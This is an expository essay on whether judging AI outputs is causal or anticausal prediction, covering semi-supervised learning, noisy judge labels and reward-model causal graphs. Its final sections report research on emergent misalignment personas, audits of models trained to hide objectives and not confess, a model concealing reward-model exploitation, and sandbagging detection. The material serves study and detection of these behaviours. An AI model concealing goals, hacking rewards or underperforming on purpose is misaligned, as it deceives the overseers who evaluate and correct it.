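# Is Judging the Quality of AI Outputs a Causal or an Anticausal Prediction Task?

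## Causal prediction, anticausal prediction and noisy labels

A judge of AI outputs labels an AI system's output for a given prompt (an answer, a program, a report or a record of actions) as, say, "correct", "helpful" or "safe". The judge may be a person, a language model instructed to grade, or a reward model, which is trained to score or compare outputs as a judge would. Developers use these labels to evaluate and train AI systems, so a judge's mistakes can end up in the next system. Reliable labels are harder to get than outputs, so it would be useful if many unlabeled outputs could make up for a shortage of reliable labels.

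A judge predicts quality from an output. According to a well-known argument in machine learning, whether unlabelled outputs provide information about quality depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the output causes its quality, the argument goes, they provide none. If a hidden factor relevant to quality helped cause the output, they might provide a good deal. The argument predates today's language models, and its standard examples are proteins and handwriting.

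### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In a prediction task, X is the input and Y is what the predictor must predict from it. Causal prediction means predicting an effect from its cause. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in the textbook chapter *Connections to Machine Learning, I*, give the example of predicting a protein from a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA). The ribosome, a molecular machine in the cell, translates the mRNA into the protein, so the prediction runs in the same direction as the biological process.

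Anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effect. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the reader infers the intention from the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, acknowledge that this direction may seem unnatural but find it common in machine learning. Here, a cause is something you can change to change the effect. Changing a cell's mRNA changes the protein it makes, but retouching the image of the 7 doesn't change which digit the writer intended.

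X and Y can also be related without either causing the other if they are confounded, meaning they share a hidden common cause. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) describes three ways to collect the same digits, one of which involves confounding. If a writer is given a list of labels and produces matching images, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses what to write and records the label alongside, the writer's choice causes both. If another person labels finished images, the image causes the label. All three methods could produce statistically identical tables of images and labels, so nobody can infer the causal structure from the table without further assumptions.

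Text works the same way. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives the example of predicting an author's intent from a text. The task is anticausal if authors declare their intent before they write, and causal if other people annotate the intent after reading the finished text. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat whichever variable came first as the cause, provided that the later one arose from it and not from a common cause. A verdict on a finished AI answer looks like the annotators' case, which would make predicting the verdict from the answer causal. But the verdict is distinct from the answer's quality, and the causal direction between answer and quality need not be the same as that between answer and verdict.

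### Independence of mechanisms and the rule of 2012

Any joint distribution of X and Y factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution P(X, Y) always equals both P(X) P(Y|X) and P(Y) P(X|Y). The causal direction determines which factors represent separate processes in the world. When predicting a protein from mRNA, P(X) is how often each strand occurs, and P(Y|X) describes the mechanism, which is the ribosome's translation of the strand. With handwritten digits, P(Y) is how often people intend to write each digit, and P(X|Y) describes the mechanism, which is the hand writing it. Someone reading the digits wants P(Y|X), which doesn't correspond to any process, so they have to compute it from the other factors by Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X).

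Independence of mechanisms is the assumption that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that turns it into its effect. This differs from statistical independence of X and Y, which would make it impossible to predict one from the other. Schölkopf and colleagues' 2021 review splits the assumption into influence (changing one factor doesn't change the other) and information (knowing one factor doesn't help describe the other). In their example, Austrian and Swiss weather stations may be at different altitudes, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both countries.

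*Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) also gives a formal version. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The two factors, P(X) and P(Y|X), are independent if, up to a constant, K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)), which means that describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately.

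The assumption is easy to believe for a ribosome but, as Jin and colleagues concede, less secure where people are involved. When one stranger questions another, how the questions arise plausibly gives no information about how the other person answers. But a teacher who knows the class will fit the questions to the pupils, so the distribution of questions does carry information about how the pupils answer, even though each question still comes before its answer and causes it. Jin and colleagues also mention hidden common causes and mechanisms that have evolved together as possible problems for the assumption.

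In 2012 Schölkopf and colleagues used the assumption of independent mechanisms to predict when semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, can help. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), but the predictor needs P(Y|X). When X causes Y, the assumption implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so they called semi-supervised learning "pointless" in this case. When Y causes X, P(X) and P(Y|X) both inherit features of the same underlying processes, so unlabelled inputs may help. The same applies when X and Y are confounded. They presented this as a hypothesis and supported it with a re-analysis of published benchmark results.

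Researchers later proved particular cases. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, still refer to a conjecture that others have proved for a class of parametric models. The shortest argument is the Bayesian one in Geiger and Kern (2025), *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*. Let θ describe how the causes are distributed and ψ describe the mechanism.

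- A labelled pair has probability p(x|θ) p(y|x, ψ).
- An unlabelled input has probability p(x|θ), with no ψ in it.
- Suppose that beliefs about θ and ψ start out separate, so that the prior is p(θ) p(ψ).
- Multiplying everything together and collecting terms gives p(θ | all inputs) × p(ψ | labelled pairs).

The unlabelled inputs appear only in the factor for θ, so no number of them would change the belief about ψ formed from the labelled pairs. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, report that Seeger obtained essentially this result in 2000 without referring to causes. The result follows from starting with separate beliefs about θ and ψ, and the direction of causation is a reason to do so.

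### Two clusters and two labels

An invented example shows what a learner can gain from unlabelled inputs in anticausal prediction. A writer intends a 1 or a 7 equally often, and a scanner records only the length of the top stroke in each image. The average length is 2 mm for intended 1s and 6 mm for intended 7s, both with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1 mm. The learner knows that each digit has a spread of this kind, but not the averages.

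Suppose a learner has two labelled images, a 1 with a stroke of 1 mm and a 7 with a stroke of 5 mm. It places the boundary halfway between them, at 3 mm, which misclassifies about 16% of the 1s and hardly any 7s, for an overall error of 8%. If the learner also has several thousand unlabelled images, whose strokes cluster around 2 mm and 6 mm, it can move the boundary to 4 mm and reduce the error to about 2.3%, the lowest possible. It still needs labels to tell which cluster contains the 7s, but the two it has are enough.

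The formula for P(Y|X) shows why. The log-odds that a stroke of x mm belongs to a 7 are 4(x − 4), and both 4s come from the two averages and the spread, which also determine the humps in P(X). More generally, Mey and Loog note that P(X) and P(Y|X) share parameters when each class has its own Gaussian distribution. The learner also relies on the cluster assumption, that inputs in one cluster have the same label.

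In the causal version of the stroke example, stroke length determines the label. A clerk stamps every image whose stroke is longer than some limit, and the learner has to predict the stamp. The learner has two labelled images, an unstamped one with a 1 mm stroke and a stamped one with a 5 mm stroke, so the limit lies somewhere between 1 and 5 mm. More images without stamping records can't narrow that range, because the clerk's limit has nothing to do with how people write. A learner who relies on the gap between the humps in the distribution of stroke lengths will put the limit at 4 mm. If the true limit is 2 mm, this learner gets 25% of images wrong, against 17% for the cruder guess of 3 mm, the midpoint of the two labelled lengths. Both von Kügelgen and colleagues and Mey and Loog warn that unlabelled data can make a predictor worse when the assumption behind their use fails.

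The clerk might have looked at a stack of images first and picked a limit in the gap between the humps. The stroke would still cause the stamp, but the humps would now help locate the limit.

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf themselves also qualify "pointless". Suppose that exactly one of four possible inputs has the label 1, nobody knows which, and the learner must name one. The learner should name the rarest input, since a mistake there adds the least error. If one input makes up 10% of cases and the others 30% each, naming the rare one gives an expected error of 30% and naming a common one gives 40%. Unlabelled inputs can therefore reduce the expected error by helping the learner find the rarest input, even though they provide no information about which input has the label 1.

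### Clean and noisy labels

The discussion so far has assumed that the few labels are correct, but a judge's verdicts often are not. The literature on label errors distinguishes the clean label Y, which is the true quality of an output, from the noisy label Ỹ, which is the judge's verdict and may differ from Y. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, describe the errors with P(Ỹ | Y, X), the probability of each verdict given the true label and the item.

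The most common simplification assumes that errors depend only on the true label. For example, a judge might pass one wrong answer in ten, whatever the wrong answer looks like. With instance-dependent label noise, the probability of an error also depends on the item. This makes the noise model much more complex. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that, for K possible labels, the model needs K² functions of the item instead of K² constants.

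Language models that serve as judges make errors of the harder kind. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Harmless padding also changed verdicts, again less often with stronger judges. Using a panel of judges only partly averages out the errors, because they are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones (the usual formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

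A judge's verdicts alone do not show how many answers are right or how often the judge errs. Suppose that a judge passes 70% of answers of a certain kind. Perhaps 70% of them are right and the judge is never wrong, or all of them are right and the judge rejects 30%, or half are right and the judge passes 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. All three cases would produce the same distribution of verdicts, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish them. The error rates are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited observable data would not determine them uniquely. Yao and colleagues state that this is the general situation for instance-dependent noise.

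Causal direction matters when training on labels from a fallible judge. If the true label helped to shape the items, the items may form clusters that do not depend on the judge's mistakes, and a few reliable labels can show which label belongs to each cluster. If the items determine the label and independence of mechanisms holds, the distribution of the items gives no information about how they should be labelled. Yao, Gong and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude in *Which is Better for Learning with Noisy Labels* that treating doubtfully labelled items as unlabelled would not help in that case, whereas the causal direction does not affect methods that model the judge's errors.

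### The question for AI outputs

For AI outputs, X is the prompt together with its output, Y is the quality of that output, and Ỹ is the judge's verdict. P(X) is determined by how often each prompt occurs and by the policy, which is the AI system's probability of producing each possible output for a given prompt. P(Y|X) is the standard of quality, which determines how good an output is as an answer to its prompt.

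Preference data are usually described as if the outputs come first and the labels depend on them. In the set-up that *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calls standard, each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The label depends on unobserved rewards that the person assigns internally to each response, given the prompt. Judging is causal prediction on this description, but the description does not cover how the responses were produced, or whether something behind them, such as an intention or knowledge in the policy, also affects their quality. If something does, output and quality are confounded, and unlabelled outputs could help under the 2012 rule.

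The prompt comes before everything else, which slightly complicates the question. The closest precedent is a study by von Kügelgen and colleagues on predicting a disease from both risk factors, which are causes, and symptoms, which are effects. They find that any useful information in data from unlabelled patients is in the distribution of symptoms given the risk factors. By analogy, the useful information in unlabelled AI outputs would be in the distribution of outputs for a given prompt. A thousand answers to one hard question might then be informative, even though the mix of prompts is not.

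Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the output causes its quality, quality (or something hidden that bears on it) causes the output, or both. The second is whether the output distribution, over all prompts or for a given prompt, carries information about which outputs are good. If causation runs only from output to quality, with no hidden common cause, then independence of mechanisms implies that the output distribution carries no such information. Without independence of mechanisms, the direction of causation doesn't settle the second question.

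Geiger and Kern give an example in which unlabelled inputs help with causal prediction. The input X has mean θ, and Y equals X plus noise with mean ψ, so X causes Y by construction. The prior gives θ and ψ each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.75 between them. If we learn from unlimited unlabelled inputs that θ is 1, the expected value of ψ rises from 0 to 0.75. Geiger and Kern insist that this information was already in the prior, and they regard a correlated prior as a poor fit for independent mechanisms. That objection is fair for a ribosome, but whether it is fair for a policy and the standard by which people judge its outputs depends on how the policy was produced.

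A task can also be anticausal without unlabelled data being any help. If 1s and 7s had the same distribution of top strokes, the writer's intention would still cause the image, but P(X) would have a single hump and unlabelled strokes would not help tell the digits apart. Correcting a fallible judge therefore depends on whether the unlabelled data carries information about the labels, and the causal direction is evidence about whether it does.

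## The case that quality is a function of the finished output

Someone marking a proof needs the problem and the proof, but doesn't need to know how the proof was written. On the causal view of judging, an output's quality depends on what it contains and what the prompt asked for, so quality is an effect of the output. If this is right, and independence of mechanisms also holds, unmarked proofs can't help anyone learn to mark.

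### Editing the proof and changing its author

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, incorrectly adds them to get 2(m + n) + 1, and declares the result even. Correcting the sum to 2(m + n + 1) would make the proof correct, but changing the grader's mark from "wrong" to "right" would leave the faulty text unchanged.

This is an intervention test, based on the idea that changing a cause is a way of changing its effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as the cornerstone of manipulability theories of causation. Editing the proof changes whether it is correct, whereas retouching the handwritten 7 did not change the intended digit.

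The causal case depends mainly on the edit to the proof, because changing the mark shows only that marks don't cause proofs, which few people would dispute. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) notes that changing an image's label likewise doesn't change the image, yet it traces both to hidden factors. In one of its examples, a medical image is labeled using a test for a pathogen, and the pathogen also produced what the image shows. Retouching that image wouldn't change the test result. Correcting the addition does repair the proof, so the causal view fits proofs better than medical images.

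*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) turns such edits into training data. A language model identifies attributes that determine quality, such as factuality, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model then trains on the two versions, with the better one marked as preferred. Combined with pairs marked as ties, these rewrites raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. The gain suggests that the edits change quality in the intended direction, although the paper acknowledges that they may also change irrelevant attributes.

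The swap test changes the author and keeps the text the same. The corrected proof would be just as correct if it had come from a student, or from a program that strings symbols together at random. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the same query and quality attributes would determine the same true reward even with a different answer generator or labeller. Correlations between quality and other features, such as length, may change with the generator or labeller. Schölkopf and colleagues similarly called independence plausible for a mechanism that "does not care what we feed into it".

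Some labels, such as honesty, fail the swap test. The same false sentence can be a lie from one author and a mistake from another, depending on what each believed. But where the prompt and output do fix the quality, the policy's intentions and knowledge can affect quality only through the output. The same proof, for example, deserves the same mark whether it was written to impress or to deceive. Intentions are then an earlier link in a causal chain (intention, output, quality) rather than a confounder, which would also need to affect quality by another route.

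The swap test shows that the standard doesn't change when the policy does, but what the policy tends to produce may still be informative about the standard. If a weak model replaces a strong one, each possible proof would get the same mark as before, but correct proofs become rarer. Someone who knew which model was stronger could use that knowledge to guess which proofs are correct.

### Labels that come after the text

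Another argument for the causal view is based on the order in which people collect the data. Jin and colleagues class summarisation, parsing and information extraction as causal, because annotators work from an existing text. They class predicting an author's attributes or the sentiment behind a review as anticausal. Question answering can be either. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators saw a piece of text and then wrote a question that it answers, so the answer came before the question. For Natural Questions, the search query came before the answer.

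*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers using a product review's text to predict how many "helpful" votes it will get. This task is causal, because site users read the text before voting. Predicting a film reviewer's star rating from the review is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion of the film shaped the text. Both labels are evaluations, but a person who grades a chatbot's answer is in the position of the site users, because they read the answer before grading it.

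This argument applies only to the verdict, not to quality itself. A similar distinction explains a disagreement over handwritten digits. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that Arjovsky and others call digit recognition causal because they want to predict the annotator's label, not the writer's intention. AI outputs also have a clean label, which nobody collects at any particular time. A proof is already correct or incorrect before a grader marks it. The case that quality itself depends on the output must therefore rest on the intervention and swap tests.

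Some labels come before the text. When Srivastava and colleagues have a language model make an answer less factual, the instruction precedes the worse answer and causes it. Predicting the label from such an answer is anticausal by Jin and colleagues' criterion. A reward model trained on a mixture of ordinary preferences and deliberate rewrites learns from both kinds of label.

### The arrow in reward-model research

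Most recent work that uses causal graphs for reward models draws the arrows from the finished response towards the label. This work usually aims to stop reward models from rewarding irrelevant features such as length.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) uses a causal graph in which a prompt and two responses determine a contextual signal, which reflects how well each response meets the needs of the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as length or formatting. The preference label depends on the contextual signal and perhaps also on the artifact, but ordinary preference data may not reveal whether the artifact has an effect. If 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer one. *RRM* therefore adds responses borrowed from other prompts to the training data. It labels a response to the right prompt as better than a borrowed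 one, and two borrowed responses as a tie, regardless of length or formatting. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%.

Srivastava and colleagues treat the true reward as the effect in their causal graph, where Liu and colleagues have the preference label. In their graph, the query and the answer's quality attributes fully determine the true reward, and length and formatting have no effect once those are given. Srivastava and colleagues are therefore making a claim about clean labels. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) also defines an ideal reward as a function of prompt and response, but gives no graph for it.

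The causal graph in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes both a true reward and a human preference label. An irrelevant factor such as length can affect the label directly, which represents the annotators' bias. This separation of reward from label comes closest to the distinction between clean and noisy labels. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the arrows run from the prompt and response, through relevant and irrelevant factors, to the reward that a model predicts.

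*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* uses the terms of medical trials, with the prompt and responses as the treatment and the preference label as the outcome. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme, but counts the prompt as context and only the pair of responses as the treatment. In both schemes, the policy helps determine which treatment a judge receives, much as a doctor decides which drug a patient gets.

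*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* allows for a hidden common cause, but places it in the user rather than in the policy's intentions or knowledge. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like such answers. Their expertise then affects both which answers they see and how they judge them. This problem arises when users write their own prompts, and assigning prompts at random removes it.

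How much does this agreement count for? These researchers chose their graphs to deal with bias, and they didn't test them against graphs in which quality, or something behind it, causes the response. The choice does have practical consequences, though. Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor that ignores an irrelevant feature must meet different conditions under different graphs:

- If the text causes the label, and feature and label are associated only through confounding, scores must have the same distribution whether or not the feature is present.
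- If the label causes the text, scores must have the same distribution among texts with the same label.

Suppose 80% of long answers and 40% of short answers are correct. A judge who always gives the true label satisfies the anticausal condition, because all correct answers get one score and all incorrect answers get another. But the judge violates the causal condition, because long answers score higher on average. Enforcing the causal condition on anticausal data could therefore penalise an accurate judge. Wang and colleagues derive their method from the causal condition, but they also try a variant that applies it separately to chosen and rejected responses, which resembles the anticausal condition.

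Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to an exception in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. In their graph, the human intention in the prompt combines with irrelevant artifacts to produce the response, and they describe their method as "anti-causal engineering". They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, which they expect to be easier when the response addresses the intention. They use the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model.

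The decoder distinguished a preferred response from a rewrite in a different style 87.7% of the time, but its accuracy in distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones was close to the 50% expected by chance. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal complements human preferences. It also shows that recovering a cause of a response need not reveal the response's quality. The intention belongs to the person who wrote the prompt, so a good and a bad answer to the same prompt share it. An intention in the policy could differ between the two answers, but this graph contains no such variable.

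### What unlabelled outputs can change

The earlier Bayesian argument against unlabelled inputs assumed that the prior factors as p(θ) p(ψ), where θ describes the distribution of prompts and outputs and ψ describes the standard of quality. The argument can be extended to any prior. D denotes the labelled outputs and U the unlabelled ones.

1. To find the belief about ψ, average over the possible values of θ: p(ψ | D, U) = ∫ p(ψ | D, U, θ) p(θ | D, U) dθ.
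2. The probability of an unlabelled output depends on θ and not on ψ. Once θ is known, U therefore adds nothing about ψ, and p(ψ | D, U, θ) = p(ψ | D, θ).
3. Substituting this gives p(ψ | D, U) = ∫ p(ψ | D, θ) p(θ | D, U) dθ. Unlabelled outputs can affect the belief about ψ only by improving the estimate of θ.
4. If the prior factors, knowing θ doesn't help with ψ either, and the earlier result follows: p(ψ | D, U) = p(ψ | D).

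Geiger and Kern prove step 2 without assuming that the prior factors. Only step 4 needs that assumption. If the prior doesn't factor, step 3 still holds and unlabelled outputs may matter.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right, and the learner has no labels. The policy gives one of the answers 70% of the time, but the learner doesn't know which. After seeing a thousand outputs, about 700 of which are A, the learner is practically certain that A is the answer the policy gives more often.

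| Learner's prior | Favours A, A right | Favours A, B right | Favours B, A right | Favours B, B right | Belief that A is right, after the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Correlated | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% |

Both learners see the same outputs and infer the same thing about the policy. The correlated learner also infers something about the right answer, because it assumed from the start that the policy favours the right answer with probability 80%. If the policy favours a popular misconception instead, this learner becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

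Geiger and Kern's experiments measure what a mistaken assumption of this kind costs. In the additive model described earlier, they varied the correlation between θ and ψ in the learner's prior and measured how much probability the learner came to assign to the true ψ, averaged over 10,000 trials. With labelled data alone, stronger correlation made learning slower. Adding unlabelled inputs had no effect under the uncorrelated prior. Under correlated priors it slowed learning further, and larger amounts did more harm. (One sentence in the paper attributes the harm to a "factorized" prior, but the results and the surrounding text make clear that the correlated prior is meant.)

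Geiger and Kern drew the true θ and ψ independently in every trial to model an independent mechanism, so every correlated prior was wrong by construction. This matters when applying their results to AI outputs. The experiments show that assuming a link that doesn't exist is harmful, but not that unlabelled inputs are harmful, or even useless, when the link is real.

Suppose that, in the same model, θ and ψ really do have a correlation of 0.75 and the learner knows this. Unlimited unlabelled inputs reveal θ exactly, which reduces the variance of the learner's belief about ψ from 1 to 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. A single labelled pair would reduce it to about 0.46. So even with this strong correlation, unlimited unlabelled inputs reduce the variance only slightly more than one labelled pair does. The benefit could be much larger in other models, but step 3 always limits it, because unlabelled outputs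 can at most reveal θ.

The derivation also assumes a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Real learners only approximate it, and Geiger and Kern acknowledge that unlabelled inputs may help such learners find better representations even when the exact answer wouldn't change.

### Can a logical fact be an effect?

A proof's correctness follows from its text and the rules of logic, just as a number's evenness follows from the number itself. It may seem odd to say that the proof causes its correctness, because the correctness is not a separate event that happens later, as a splash is when a stone falls into water.

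*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) explains why relations like this cause trouble for standard causal models. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of the low-density and high-density kinds. A standard model allows interventions on all three quantities at once, so someone could set the two kinds to 100 and 50 and the total to 400, which is impossible. The paper extends the models with constraints that exclude such combinations.

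Correctness has the same problem. Nobody can make a faulty proof correct without changing either the proof or the rules of logic. The intervention test avoided this difficulty by changing the grader's mark, which is separate from the proof. Changing the clean label would require changing the proof itself. The test therefore establishes that correctness depends on the text, but not that it is an effect in the full sense.

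The objection has less force for other kinds of quality. If "helpful" means that an answer helped its reader, helpfulness depends on a later event that the answer causes. Likewise, a program that deletes the wrong files causes damage when someone runs it.

More importantly, the derivation never uses causation. It requires the probability of a label to depend only on the prompt, the output and ψ, and the probability of an unlabelled output to depend only on θ. Step 4 also requires θ and ψ to be independent under the prior. A fixed logical relation meets the first requirement at least as well as a causal mechanism such as a ribosome does. Mey and Loog describe a result by Hansen that also makes no assumptions about how the data arose. By that result, unlabelled data can be ignored if the model of the inputs and the model of the labels share no parameters.

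Even when the arrow runs from output to quality, the distribution of outputs can help a learner predict quality. Mey and Loog describe an example by Göpfert and others in which the input distribution determines the best classifier. A learner who knows that distribution can classify without error, while one with only labelled data improves gradually. The process in this example still generates the input first and the label afterwards, but the labelling rule depends on the input distribution.

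So proponents of the causal view can drop the word "cause" and keep their conclusion if they can still justify the factored prior. For the ribosome, the justification was physical, because the machinery works the same way whatever mRNA it receives. The rules of logic are likewise the same whoever writes a proof, but the prior describes what a learner believes, and a learner who can't check every proof is uncertain about which ones those rules allow. Such a learner may reasonably expect a good mathematician to write mostly correct proofs. Its beliefs about the writer and about correctness are then linked from the start, even though the writer has no influence on the rules.

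## The case that outputs come from hidden intentions

A mathematician who wanted to slip a false theorem past a referee would write a different proof from one who wanted to get it right. The aim comes before the proof and shapes it, much as the intention to write a 7 shapes the handwritten digit. A language model may similarly take on an aim or a character, such as a helpful assistant or a saboteur, and write its output accordingly. Predicting the aim from the output would then be anticausal, and unlabelled outputs could help train the predictor.

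"Intention" here means an internal state of the policy that steers what it writes. The argument doesn't require the policy to be conscious.

### Outputs as a mixture

Let z be the intention and x an output for a given prompt. If the policy settles on z and then writes x, the output distribution for that prompt is a mixture:

P(x) = Σ_z P(z) P(x|z)

P(z) is how often the policy has each intention, and P(x|z) is how it writes when it has that intention.

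Suppose a prompt contains 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each option is right 25 times. In 90% of its outputs the policy tries to do well, and it picks option C about 25 times. In the other 10% it tries to do badly by picking C 60% of the time, regardless of the question. Someone without an answer key who counts the Cs in each of several thousand outputs will find a large cluster around 25 and a small one around 60, with almost nothing in between. A learner who knows the intention behind one output from each cluster can then label both clusters.

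The groups are visible because all 100 answers in an output share one intention. If each output held a single answer, C would make up 28.5% of answers (0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 60%), and a policy with no hidden intention and a mild preference for C could produce the same percentage. With two answers per output, the two policies differ. If answers are independent given the intention, the mixture gives two Cs in 9.2% of outputs, and the policy with the mild preference gives two Cs in 8.1%. An intention is therefore easier to detect in long outputs than in short ones.

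The formula alone is very weak evidence for hidden intentions, because any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. The case needs evidence that such intentions exist, that they detectably affect the outputs, and that outputs grouped by intention differ in quality, not just in tone or language.

### From simulated authors to personas

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model has to infer something about a text's author to predict the next word well. In a toy experiment, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, without author labels, from an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from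 the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for the first type made the network write that type's statements 89% of the time.

A 2017 experiment by Radford and others, which Andreas also describes, is closer to the judging problem. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron turned out to track sentiment, and its value predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. If the reviewer's opinion shaped the review, this is the kind of benefit from unlabelled text that the 2012 rule allows in anticausal prediction. However, someone still needed ratings to find out which neuron to read.

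However, Andreas points out that a language model has no fixed beliefs when it starts a text, and that each word it samples narrows down what kind of author it is imitating. Early words may therefore cause the intention, which then causes the later words. The later words still share an intention, so they may still form groups, but the model is less like someone who decides on a 7 before picking up the pen.

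Further training may give AI assistants a more settled character. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the mixture, this concentrates P(z) on one persona. In its summary of the persona selection model, Anthropic says it is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation. The concentration is also incomplete. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the Assistant persona to a direction in the model's internal activity, and reports that some ordinary conversations make the model drift away from that persona.

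The best experimental evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into 2.1 million separate features. They then picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen, amplified each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

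The strongest of the ten features responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad advice referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely connected with these features included recurring stories about villains.

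Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, isolated the supposed author from the text. The model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected who the model took the speaker to be. Nadaf extracted a few directions from these differences before any harmful training took place, and then tested what they do:

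| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training, nothing blocked | 27.7% |
| Harmful training, persona directions blocked throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful training, equally many random directions blocked | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, persona directions added at full strength | 45.4% |

These are interventions on the hidden state, so they are better evidence of causation than a correlation between persona and output would be. But they cover only one model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give. Misalignment fell by about a third when the directions were blocked only after the harmful training, so either the persona directions aren't the only route from training to behaviour or late blocking is a weaker intervention.

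None of this shows that a model's everyday outputs fall into separate groups. Harmful training might make a harmful persona more frequent, which would change P(z) but leave the groups intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that such training instead reduces the differences between personas. This would make the distributions P(x|z) more similar and unlabelled outputs harder to sort.

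### Hidden aims in ordinary outputs

Audits of models with hidden objectives give some idea of how well an outsider can detect a model's aim. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to continue.

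Flattery and self-promotion showed in ordinary replies, and the investigator found them reliably. Other behaviours may appear only in particular contexts. For example, no number of replies about cooking would reveal a loyalty that affects only replies about foreign policy. More data from the same model also can't help if the model always has the same aim. Such a model contributes only one component to the mixture, so its outputs don't divide into honest and dishonest groups, and the contrast would have to come from another model.

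Evidence of a hidden intention is sometimes in a model's internal states but not in its outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) examined a model whose developers had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward model and to conceal this. The model almost never admitted the exploitation when asked, but an added "honest persona", with access to the model's internal states, detected it with 96% accuracy.

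Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has been easier to see in small models. Neuropsychologists have long used forced-choice questions to test for faked memory problems. People who don't know the answers score at chance, so a score far below chance suggests that someone knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions, like the policy that picked too many Cs, rather than avoiding the right answers. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) likewise looks for underperformance in a series of test scores instead of a single result.

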